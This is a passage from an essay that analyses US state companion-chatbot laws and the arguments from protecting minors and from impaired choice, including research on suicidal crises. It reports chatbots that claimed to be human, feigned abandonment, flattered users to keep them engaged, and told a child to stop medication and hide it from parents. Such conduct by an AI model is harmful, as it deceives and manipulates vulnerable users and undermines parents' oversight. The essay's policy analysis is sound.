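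The 15-year-old who chats for four hours a night would get one break reminder in California or Oregon, an hour before she stops. She might get none if she gave a false age. The protections for minors in California's SB 243 apply only when the operator actually knows that the user is a minor. Oregon requires only that the operator have "reason to believe" this, so she may be covered if she mentions her tenth-grade homework, even if she entered a false birthday. Washington's rules apply to known minors and to chatbots directed to minors, a phrase that the statute does not define.

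Washington goes furthest on engagement design. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent what the legislature calls "manipulative engagement techniques", which include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, romantic bonding, and prompts to come back for companionship. A chatbot may not act lonely or abandoned when a minor tries to leave, encourage the minor to keep things from their parents, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon bans similar displays of distress, as well as rewards, on a variable schedule or otherwise, meant to keep a minor chatting. Slot machines use variable rewards to hold a player's attention by paying out unpredictably.

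These limits apply only to users under 18. From January 2027, an operator in Washington that sent one of Noé Campo's "I miss you" emails to a user it knew was 17 would probably break the law, while HB 2225 would allow the same message to an 18-year-old. If the technique is manipulative, as the legislature's label implies, it is hard to see why it becomes acceptable when the user turns 18. Minors may be easier to manipulate, which is a reason to protect them more than adults, but the statute gives adults no protection from these techniques.

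The rules on sexual content vary mainly in wording. California's SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop a chatbot from "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. Oregon's law also covers suggestions, and Washington's extends to "suggestive dialogue", which could include much ordinary flirting.

Californians and Oregonians who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington instead makes every violation an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act. Its courts allow private suits under that act for injury to "business or property" but not for personal injury. A subscriber might therefore recover her fees, but parents suing over a child's death would need another claim, such as negligence.

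### California's and New York's second laws

California has already rewritten its rules for minors. Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. Its main duties start on July 1, 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From then on, an operator must by default end a child's session after one hour and limit the child to two hours a day. It must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings, using an account linked to the child's.

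For the 15-year-old, this limit is far more intrusive than a break reminder, which she could ignore. She could not persuade the chatbot to extend the limit, and her parents, who believe she is asleep, have probably not linked an account that would let them lift it. But the limit applies to each operator separately, so she could spend two hours on one company's app and then two more on another's.

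SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from claiming consciousness or emotion to children, expressing romantic interest in them, flattering them disproportionately, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which is slightly stricter than the statute. Operators must also notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

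The new law seems to leave a gap in the first half of 2027, when operators will not have to send minors break reminders. It deletes SB 243's special duties to minors, including the break reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, but the replacement rules start on July 1. Operators must then provide "usage reminders", at intervals the law does not fix. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and operators that already send reminders have little reason to stop for six months.

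SB 1119 could also affect adults, although its title refers only to children. An operator must either determine its users' ages, normally from an age signal sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the protections meant for children. If a service chose the second option, the 40-year-old would face the two-hour limit until the operator actually knew she was an adult. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a compulsory break for adults, but it is a side effect of protecting children, and an adult can avoid it by showing her age.

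New York's second law has the same structure. The legislature passed it in early June 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may provide only to users they have determined are not minors. An adult who refuses an age check therefore gets the child's version. Operators cannot simply accept a user's word that she is an adult, but they must offer at least one way to prove age that either does not depend on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them.

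The twelve features include much of what makes a chatbot a companion. With a minor, a chatbot may not present itself as a human character, real or fictional, or imply that it has a personal relationship with the user. It may not flatter the minor, offer personal opinions, or use personal matters that the minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The first of these rules alone would make the *Game of Thrones* character that Sewell Setzer talked to illegal for a 14-year-old. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes the law as a ban on offering children companion chatbots that engage in the prohibited conduct. Few chatbots could avoid all of that conduct and still feel like companions.

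This law also covers much more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, and it exempts a customer-service bot or research tool offered to the public only if the software cannot discuss anything else. It plainly covers ChatGPT. Gluck told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, will have to decide whether a chatbot that tells a student her essay is good is giving an honest assessment, a personal opinion or flattery.

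New York's 2025 law remains in force alongside the new one, so adults there keep their AI-status reminders and crisis protocol.

Two other California bills died when the two-year legislative session ended. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) records that the Assembly's companion to SB 1119 went to the inactive file on August 30, 2026, at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, SB 1119's author. SB 300, Padilla's bill to strengthen SB 243, had passed the Senate 38–0 but also went to the inactive file on August 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026).

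AB 2023 would have barred chatbots from being "excessively sycophantic" with children. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, and treated it as excessive when it was likely to impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That is close to a legal test for whether a chatbot has made a choice less voluntary, and the test does not depend on the user's age. SB 1119 is less precise. It prohibits praise "disproportionate to the context", which is easier to recognize in a transcript, but this wording does not identify what is wrong with such praise.

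### Other states and Congress

Idaho enacted a chatbot law, S 1297, in spring 2026. FPF reported at the time that Georgia's SB 540, which included age checks for sexually explicit chatbots and tools for parents, was awaiting the governor's decision. It also reported that legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year. Tobey and colleagues' count of twelve states is still a reasonable minimum for December 2026. The new laws in New York and California that autumn don't raise the count, because both states already had a chatbot law.

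Trackers report different totals partly because some count statutes and others count states, and partly because they define companion chatbot laws differently. For example, Utah regulates mental-health chatbots, and Maine requires businesses to disclose chatbots that customers might mistake for people. Whether these count as companion chatbot laws depends on how closely a law must concern companionship. Counts limited to laws in force will also be much higher in January 2027 than in December 2026.

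Congress has done little so far, as Levy reported in late October. FPF lists three federal proposals: the SAFE Bots Act, Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, and Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act. A federal law could override the state rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws, but he told them to exempt laws on child safety. If Congress followed that plan, the duties to minors would be more likely to survive than the reminders and crisis protocols that states require for adults. State legislators who want their laws to last therefore have a practical reason to focus on children, whether or not they think adults also need protection.

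### The reasons lawmakers gave

Most of lawmakers' stated reasons are about minors. When Hochul signed New York's second law, she called herself the state's "mom Governor" and spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member and co-author of SB 1119, told reporters that parents of teenagers "know the youth mental health crisis in an everyday reality", as Lecher reported. In these remarks, neither politician explained why a teenager's choice deserves less deference than an adult's, presumably because both thought the reason was obvious.

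Washington's legislators gave a fuller explanation in the text of HB 2225. They found that companion chatbots carry significant risks, "particularly to minors", because young users are more likely to lose sight of the difference between human and artificial interaction. This could lead to emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material, or the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts. If confusion is the problem, the reasoning supports an hourly reminder to minors that the chatbot is an AI. It gives less support to the ban on romantic bonding, because such bonding can create dependency even in a teenager who knows the chatbot isn't human.

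In California, lawmakers have cited evidence about adults in support of rules for children. In 2025, the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1064, a bill to restrict minors' access to chatbots, included the story of a woman with schizophrenia. Her sister said that ChatGPT had told the woman she did not have the illness, and that the woman then stopped taking her medication. The analysis continued, "These concerns are magnified for children." The concerns may be greater for children, but if a chatbot can persuade a woman to abandon the treatment that keeps her well, she also has a strong claim to protection, and AB 1064 was not designed to provide it. The California Legislature's (2026) analysis of SB 1119 for the Assembly Judiciary Committee similarly refers to harms "especially for child users".

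Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, hours after signing SB 243. The bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversation or encourage self-harm. Newsom supported its goal but feared that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, Newsday (2025) reported. He thus accepted that the state may protect minors from their own choices, but worried that they would lose too much. SB 1119 seems to address this concern, since the law allows children limited access instead of making access depend on a guarantee. OpenAI supported it on similar grounds, praising its combination of protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

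Impaired choice is the natural justification for the crisis protocols, although lawmakers seldom put it that way. Washington's legislature said it wanted safeguards for users who express suicidal thoughts or "emotional crisis", and did not limit them to minors. Oregon's *SB 1546 A Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026) describes the bill as creating duties toward users with suicidal or self-harming thoughts, "with additional requirements for minors". The bill came from the Senate's interim committee on early childhood and behavioral health, which covers both groups.

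New York's legislators were also concerned about vulnerable adults. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) attributes a package of bills from the committee that Senator Kristen Gonzalez chairs to worries about the effects of chatbots "especially on minors and in mental health settings". For minors, the committee approved the bill that became the state's second law. For people seeking mental-health support, it approved S 7263, which would stop AI from impersonating licensed professionals such as therapists. Adults' illness was part of the reason for S 7263, but the bill prohibits a form of deception, so an operator could obey it without assessing anyone's mental state.

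Lawmakers' other recurring reason is wrongdoing by companies, which they often combine with the argument about minors. At the signing of SB 1119 and twelve other child-safety bills, Newsom said that parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms". His complaint that companies have overpowered families would apply even if teenagers had perfect judgment. Washington's legislature made the same kind of argument in law by classing every violation of HB 2225 as unfair or deceptive, including failure to maintain a crisis protocol, even though an operator without one may not have deceived anybody.

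New York's second law defines a feature as "deceptive as to minors" if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. The wording closely resembles *Guggenheimer v. Ginzburg* (1977), in which New York's highest court interpreted a consumer law as protecting customers in general, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". New York already had a tradition of protecting gullible adults from sellers, but its legislators chose to apply it only to minors in this law.

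No legislator or governor quoted above argued for overriding a competent adult's informed choice. Several acknowledged what users would lose under such a rule. Washington's legislature found that companion chatbots may offer "accessible emotional support", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) connects their popularity to a "societal loneliness epidemic". The 40-year-old could cite both in her own defence. Free speech law is another reason for legislators to be cautious. Gluck thinks some of Oregon's limits may raise First Amendment concerns even though they apply only to minors.

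Nor did any of the lawmakers argue that users might later regret their choices. Washington's warning about emotional dependency comes closest, since a person who gradually becomes dependent may later regret evenings that each seemed worthwhile at the time. But the legislators listed dependency as a risk to minors and did not discuss regret. This omission is surprising because break reminders are hard to justify any other way when the user is an adult who is neither deceived nor in crisis. That user already has the facts, and the reminder only prompts her to consider whether she will be glad tomorrow that she kept chatting tonight. California and Oregon avoided having to make that argument by requiring break reminders only for minors.

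## The case from protecting minors

Politicians who defend chatbot rules as child protection rarely spell out their argument, perhaps because almost everyone accepts it. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Adults may make their own mistakes because they have settled judgment, which minors do not have yet.
2. Until minors have it, adults owe them protection, including protection from their own choices.
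3. Companion chatbots expose minors to serious harms that immaturity makes harder to notice or resist.
4. The state may therefore restrict what operators offer to minors, without asking whether a particular child chose freely.

The conclusion goes further than soft paternalism. A tattooist who turns away a drunk customer is judging that customer's state that evening, whereas a rule based on this argument applies to everyone below a certain age. A 17-year-old who has read the research on companion chatbots and still wants one is subject to the same rule as an impulsive 12-year-old.

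### Mill's exception and the developmental evidence

Mill excluded minors from the harm principle so that society could prepare them for adulthood. In *On Liberty* he pointed out that society has "the whole period of childhood and nonage" to make people capable of rational conduct. He meant this mainly as a reason to leave adults alone, since a society that has failed by then has itself to blame. But it also suggests that rules about children should be judged by whether they help produce adults who can run their own lives. A rule that kept a girl away from companion chatbots until she turned eighteen but taught her nothing about them would protect her as a child without preparing her to use them as an adult.

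Mill left the law to decide when childhood ends, referring only to "the age which the law may fix". His text therefore allows an age limit but gives legislators no basis for choosing the age.

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Cognitive capacity, which includes working memory, reached adult levels at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which includes impulse control and resistance to peer pressure, did not until after 18. Steinberg has long argued that 16-year-olds can therefore make unhurried decisions about as well as adults, but do worse when they are excited, upset or under pressure.

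Teenagers probably make poor decisions when they are talking to a companion at one in the morning. The research supports session limits and break reminders fairly well, because they apply when self-control is weakest. It gives less support to overruling a 16-year-old who considers on a Saturday morning whether to use a companion at all. It might even favour letting her set her own time limit in advance, though under California's SB 1119 only a parent can change the limit.

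There is much less research on teenagers' use of chatbots. The American Psychological Association warned in a 2025 health advisory that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a chatbot's accuracy and intent, and may mistake simulated empathy for real understanding. Officials have often relied on the more general point that minors are still developing. *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review* (Ruckle, 2025), a slide deck by Washington State's chief privacy officer, describes minors as "still developing and more vulnerable to emotional dependency". The deck, which credits ChatGPT's help, is better evidence of how officials were thinking than of how teenagers develop.

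### Whether chatbots exploit immaturity

Some of the reported conduct does look like exploitation of a child. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about complaints from parents. The California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1119 lists these complaints. In one, a chatbot told a child that it was a real human and felt abandoned. In another, a chatbot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. No court has tested these complaints. An adult with a job and a pharmacist would be harder to isolate in this way.

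Yet many of the same techniques work on adults. The committee's analysis also cites a study in *Science* in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. It quotes Minnesota's attorney general, who reported that even trained engineers mistake chatbots for humans. Companion chatbots may exploit a readiness to form attachments that persists into adulthood.

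The argument can survive this objection. Towns require fences around swimming pools to keep small children out, even though pools do not exploit anyone's immaturity and adults drown too. Protecting minors is justified if the danger is serious and minors are worse at handling it. But this does not explain why Washington's limits on manipulation stop at 18.

### What the argument explains in the laws

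This argument accounts for much of what the states have enacted. Teenagers are worse than adults at stopping something enjoyable, so California and Oregon require break reminders only for minors. Teenagers are also more impulsive and care more about social approval, so Washington and Oregon restrict emotional appeals and rewards that keep them chatting. New York's second law goes furthest by barring minors from companion relationships with chatbots. At the signing, according to LaCasse, Governor Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". Such a ban would be very hard to defend for competent adults, and the law does not impose it on them.

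All four states require crisis protocols for users of every age. The argument from immaturity alone does not justify applying these protocols to adults. It also does not justify New York's requirement that chatbots remind adults every three hours that they are talking to an AI, or Washington's rule that a chatbot must not claim to be human even to an adult who wants it to.

New York's second law, in the text from the New York State Senate, lists features that are unsafe for minors, including messages that facilitate suicide and messages that encourage users to isolate themselves or avoid professional help. The law doesn't stop an operator from providing all of these to anyone who has passed an age check. Other laws may well forbid it, and the state's 2025 law still requires a crisis protocol. But writing the prohibition as child protection gives the impression that encouraging a user to avoid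 a doctor is wrong only because of the user's age.

### The line at 18

People mature gradually and at different speeds, so any age cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and legislators have not settled on one. The federal children's privacy law covers children under 13. Lecher reported that Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which protects chatbot users under 18, on the same day as a law that protects users under 16 from "addictive" social media features. The difference between those two ages probably has more to do with separate negotiations over the bills than with any theory of adolescence, though companions may be harder to handle than an endless feed of videos.

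Oregon allows chatbots to refer users under 25 to a youthline. This doesn't extend childhood to 25, because a 23-year-old loses nothing by being given a different phone number and is free to ignore it. The state needs far less evidence to offer someone extra help than to restrict him. Neuroscience doesn't supply a natural boundary at 25 either. In *Searching for Signatures of Brain Maturity* (2016), the psychologist Leah Somerville explained that different features of the brain level off at different ages, with no agreed point at which a brain counts as mature.

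The main defence of a fixed age is that testing each person's maturity would be worse. The US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before 18 in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). It conceded that some teenagers are more mature than some adults will ever be, but still drew the line at 18. Individual testing would be especially unattractive for chatbots. Even if an operator could estimate a teenager's maturity from her conversations, it would have to analyse her most private thoughts, and it would earn more money if it found her mature.

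A rule based on fixed ages can still give older teenagers more freedom. GovBuddy's text of SB 1119 requires parental controls that can shut off access entirely for children under 16, but not for those aged 16 or 17. The law handles emancipated minors badly, however. California courts can emancipate teenagers who live apart from their parents and manage their own money, and SB 1119 no longer counts their parents as parents. Only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit, so the law as written seems to keep an emancipated 17-year-old who can sign a lease under that limit until she turns 18.

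### What teenagers would lose

In late 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* that safe companions can give young people support at any hour, nonjudgmental tutoring, and a place to try out sides of themselves they would hide in real life. It added that most teenagers who use companions see them as a tool, not a friend. Newsom's objection to AB 1064, which he vetoed in October 2025, was closer to Mill's point about education. In his veto message, which accompanies the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he argued that the state cannot prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

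Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, backed both AB 1064 and the New York bill. Its founder, James Steyer, said in a statement that chatbots can quickly turn from "a homework helper to a sexualized relationship or even a suicide coach" (Common Sense Media, 2026). Because the same software does both, parents cannot approve the homework help and refuse the rest. In a New York State Senate release, Steyer said that nobody under 18 should use *unsafe* companions. Common Sense Media also worked with OpenAI for part of 2026 on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, which the two later dropped, so it evidently does not want to keep teenagers away from AI altogether.

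ITIF and Common Sense Media both accept that a safe companion would be fine for teenagers. They disagree about whether companies can build one soon and what should happen in the meantime. New York's legislators seem to have concluded that the simulated relationship is itself the hazard, so removing the hazard would remove most of the companion. California's legislators allow the relationship in limited amounts, without romance or claims that the chatbot has feelings. ITIF's objections are strong against New York's approach and the proposed federal ban in the GUARD Act. They are weaker against SB 1119, which preserves access and relies heavily on the parental controls that ITIF recommends.

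Laws that allow minors limited access to companion chatbots can still lead companies to exclude them entirely. Under SB 1119, an operator that excludes minors avoids the child-safety audits, risk assessments and default settings, and mainly has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Character.AI had already announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025. ITIF presents the ban as a response to SB 243, while the Assembly committee attributes it to the lawsuits. A small company with few teenage subscribers may find it cheaper to turn them away than to make its product suitable for them.

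### Whether parents should decide

Even if minors need protection, the state need not provide it. ITIF would have legislators require better controls and clearer information about what companions talk about, and let families choose. Parents, unlike legislators, know whether their child is lonely or just curious.

The family law scholar Clare Huntington gives several replies in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*. Many children understand the technology better than their parents do. Some questions, such as whether a mental health app works, are beyond any one family. And the state already limits parents' discretion, since they have to send their children to school and cannot put them to work full time. She also thinks a law can alert parents to a risk they had not recognized. That could matter a good deal, because parents cannot make decisions about use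 they don't know about, and according to polling that Ruckle cites, only 37% of parents know that their children use AI companions.

These replies justify protective defaults better than they justify overruling attentive parents. SB 1119 fits this distinction because parents can relax its time limits. It also exempts operators from alerting a parent to a threat of self-harm if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. New York's second law has no exception for parental consent, so a mother could not authorize a companion with the prohibited features even if she believed, perhaps on a therapist's advice, that it would help her withdrawn 17-year-old practise conversation.

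Supporters of New York's rule need to show that such features are too dangerous for any parent to permit, as the law assumes about full-time factory work. Huntington's example of a companion called "Possessive Boyfriend" may meet that standard. She says its behaviour matches, item by item, a domestic violence hotline's list of warning signs, and she questions whether a company should be able to sell it to a 13-year-old. But New York also prohibits a chatbot from remembering from one day to the next that a boy is nervous about an exam, which is probably not too dangerous for a parent to permit.

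### How rules for minors reach adults

An operator that must treat minors differently needs a way to identify them. The actual-knowledge standard in California's SB 243 places no burden on adults, but it gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard makes it harder for companies to claim they didn't know. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that Washington's bill imposed heavier duties once an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, but was vague about what the operator had to do to find out. The foundation, which favours free markets, predicted that companies would either collect too much personal information or restrict everyone.

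New York's text is confusing in a different way, because it requires age checks but defines a minor as someone the operator actually knows to be one. The Business Council objected to this combination in an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, but the final version keeps both provisions. In practice the age check matters more, because the listed features stay off until a user passes it.

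Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age, and some methods burden adults much more than others. The least burdensome is the age signal that California will use from 2027. A parent who sets up a child's phone or computer enters the child's age, and the operating system or app store then tells each app which of four age brackets the user falls into, without revealing who the user is. Adults don't have to show an identity document, but apps will treat a child who borrows a parent's tablet as an adult.

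Identity document checks are harder to fool, but they tie a legal name to an account. Face scans don't require a name, but when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated age-estimation software in 2024, even good algorithms were typically off by around three years. A cautious operator would therefore have to ask many people in their early twenties for further proof, and the 23-year-old in crisis might be locked out or given the children's version.

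ITIF regards age verification as a privacy risk for adults. The risk is greater for companion chatbots than for most websites because an operator may hold years of a user's confessions under the same account. New York tries to limit the risk by requiring operators to offer a more private method and to delete age-check data immediately. Steyer has also called for "privacy-protective" age assurance. Adults might still reasonably worry that a company that sends "I miss you" emails won't delete their documents as promised.

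Even when they are heavy, though, these burdens on adults are not paternalistic, because they exist to protect children. An adult also proves her age for children's sake when she buys alcohol, and Mill's principle allows society to impose some burdens on one person to protect another. The right objection to a particular check is that it burdens adults too much for the protection it gives. A face scan may well be justified if it keeps most 13-year-olds away from sexual role-play, but it is probably not justified to require an adult's passport before her chatbot can express an opinion about a film.

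Some operators will avoid the checks by giving everyone the children's version, which SB 1119 expressly allows. This would ruin a companion app's business in New York, because the children's version cannot have a personal relationship with anyone. A general assistant could do it more easily, by no longer flattering any of its users or asking them unprompted questions about their feelings. Adults who use ChatGPT for company may therefore lose more than customers of a dedicated companion app, who can show their age and keep using it as before. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked California's legislature to apply SB 1119 to all users. That proposal needs a different argument, because immaturity cannot justify protecting people who are mature.

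### The verdict on the test cases

The argument justifies firm intervention for the 15-year-old. The state may require the operator to interrupt her, end the session after an hour and stop the chatbot from pleading with her to stay, even if she sincerely wants to continue. Her parents' ignorance strengthens the case for default limits. Whether the state may take the companion away depends on how much good it does her and whether a safer version would do her as much good.

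The argument does not apply to the other four users, who are adults. It gives no reason to refer the suicidal 23-year-old to a crisis line or to stop a chatbot from affirming the 50-year-old's delusions. It is no basis for deciding whether the terminally ill adult should get a conversation or a hotline number. The contented 40-year-old may have to prove her age so that users like the 15-year-old can be protected, but the argument does not justify interrupting her once she has.

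## The case from impaired choice

Adults sometimes make choices that are not really their own. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that the authorities know is unsafe. The man wants to reach the other side and does not know about the danger. If there is no time to warn him, Mill argues, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

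Mill's bridge example permits force only when the danger is certain and a warning would come too late. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man himself can judge whether his errand is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in a "state of excitement or absorption" that keeps them from thinking clearly. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* interprets him as accepting interference only when the decision itself is defective, which is the same as the soft position.

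A companion chatbot is like the risky bridge, since nobody thinks it harms every user. On this view, the state may make operators warn adults, but it may go further only for adults whose condition fits the exception.

### Feinberg's sliding standard

Joel Feinberg turned the exception into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He began by describing a perfectly voluntary choice, in which the person is competent and knows the relevant facts and likely consequences. Nobody is coercing her or manipulating her by subtler means such as hypnotic suggestion. Her judgment is not temporarily distorted by impulse, fatigue, agitation, rage, depression, drink, pain, neurotic compulsion or time pressure.

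Hardly any real choice meets all these conditions. People accept marriage proposals when they are highly emotional and decide to take an aspirin when they have a headache. A state that required choices to be perfectly voluntary could interfere with almost any of them, and soft paternalism would then differ little from hard paternalism.

This is why Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough for the stakes. If someone spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a bystander should not interfere. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, the bystander should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. A choice must also be more voluntary when harm is more likely. Because death is permanent, Feinberg always wanted some serious check on a decision to die. He demanded less voluntariness from an old patient in incurable pain than from a depressed young person,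 since death may harm the patient less.

A choice can be unreasonable without being impaired. A smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway may be foolish, but the choice is still his. An extremely strange choice can be a reason to check whether someone's judgment is impaired, but it does not prove that it is. Many people think that loving a chatbot is absurd, but their opinion is not evidence that a person who loves one has lost her judgment.

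### Four defects and the clauses that address them

AI-status reminders address ignorance. Mill defended compulsory warning labels on poisons on the ground that a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. His argument supports the reminders less strongly, because a poison label names the danger and "you are talking to software" does not. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a Fudan University report on the New York and California laws, that disclosure can correct a false belief, but dependence develops gradually, after the user has read the notice.

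California requires the notice for adults only where a reasonable person would be misled, which closely fits the argument from ignorance. New York's notice every three hours needs a different defence, and Mill's word "absorption" suggests one. Someone deep in a long role-play may know that the character is software but not be thinking about it. Feinberg similarly thought that a person could be dimly aware of a risk without taking it to heart, and that a choice made in that state might fall short of voluntary.

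Crisis protocols address mental disturbance. A person in acute despair may badly misjudge how long it will last, or whether anyone could help. The protocols in California and Washington also require operators to withhold some content, so they go beyond warning and come closer to physically holding back the man at the bridge.

Washington's and Oregon's limits on engagement design, which now cover only minors, are aimed at manipulation. Xin and colleagues adopt a definition of online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. If a product manipulates users this way, their choices are less voluntary at any age, so the argument from impaired choice supports extending these limits to adults.

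Break reminders are meant to help with compulsion, but they do more for users who have lost track of time. A compulsive user typically knows that she should stop and has already failed to, so a reminder gives her no new information. Feinberg's remedy for people who act against their own better judgment was for them to bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The chatbot equivalent would be a limit that a user sets on a calm afternoon and cannot lift at one in the morning. New York, California, Washington and Oregon do not require operators to offer adults such a limit.

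The user can dismiss either kind of reminder and type her next message. If she was mistaken or absorbed, the notice gives her a chance to reconsider. If she carries on, that is weak evidence that she means to, since people routinely close pop-ups without reading them. A warning needs far less justification than seizing someone, and it is what Mill recommended when a person is about to cross a bridge that might well hold. The one-hour session limit in California's SB 1119 does stop the user, and the state relies on immaturity to justify it.

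### How long suicidal crises last

The case for a crisis protocol is strongest if suicidal crises are short. Even a brief interruption might then last until the person can think clearly again.

Advocates most often cite Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978), a follow-up of 515 people who were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. PsychiatryOnline reports that 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. It also repeats a common claim that Seiden followed them for an average of 26 years. That is almost certainly too long, because the follow-up ended in 1971, when the bridge was 34 years old, and included people stopped that same year.

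The result is encouraging but has limits. The remaining 6%, or about 30 people, died by suicide, accident or other violence. If most of those deaths were suicides, their suicide rate was many times higher than the general population's. The people who were stopped may also have been more hesitant than those who died without being stopped. And rescuers physically held them back, which a hotline number on a screen cannot do.

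Later studies of people who had survived a suicide attempt or other self-harm also found that most never died by suicide, but that a crisis that had passed could return. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had received medical care after harming themselves. Typically, 16% harmed themselves again within a year without dying, and about 2% died by suicide in that time. After more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* (Suominen and colleagues, 2004) followed 100 patients in Helsinki for 37 years. Thirteen died by suicide, some of them decades later.

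Other researchers have asked survivors how quickly they moved from thought to action. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, questioned 82 patients within three days of an attempt. Nearly half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of their first thought of suicide in that episode. Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among patients in India, with the middle half of answers ranging from five minutes to two hours. ScienceAlert described a study of more than 280 people in which most of those who had attempted suicide had contemplated it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours.

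These figures may not describe the people who discuss suicide with chatbots, which would weaken the strong case they seem to make for interruption. Someone who acts within ten minutes may never open a chatbot, while someone who discusses suicide with one for weeks probably belongs with the slower group. Deisenhammer and colleagues found that patients who had taken longer showed higher suicidal intent. By his family's account, Mathias Habib kept using ChatGPT for weeks after his first suicidal messages, so a short delay may not have been enough. But there are more chances to help people in the slower group. In India, the patients who took more than two hours were more likely to have seen a health professional recently.

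The short times also depend on what people remember and what they count as the beginning. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* covers 176 people who had thought about suicide but said they had never made a plan. About 65% of them had thought of a method, and 29% of those who answered a further question had taken a preparatory step. A crisis that a survivor remembers as lasting ten minutes may have been developing for much longer. *Proximal Risk for Suicide*, the protocol for a newer study, says that crises are typically brief but notes that most research relies on long-term recall.

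Researchers can avoid much of this problem by questioning people several times a day on their phones. Kleiman and colleagues did this with 90 adults for up to 28 days, and reported in 2017 that more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thinking differed substantially from the rating a few hours earlier. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, also concludes that suicidal thoughts vary considerably over time. But a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them two years later, as Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues note in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation* (2023).

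Many suicidal people also want to live and to die at the same time. In *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (2024), Teismann, Britton and Forkmann argue that this ambivalence is present throughout the suicidal process, including its final phase. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026), 12 of 15 people who had survived an attempt described a sudden decision. One said that the doubts had gone quiet without being resolved. The study cites earlier research in which 41% to 50% of people were ambivalent at the time of their attempt and 36% to 43% were ambivalent about having survived.

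For a soft paternalist, the important finding is that a suicidal message sent at a bad moment is poor evidence of a person's settled wishes. That justifies stopping to find out more. But none of these studies measured voluntariness, and a person who later changes his mind may still have chosen freely the first time.

### Circular reasoning about the wish to die

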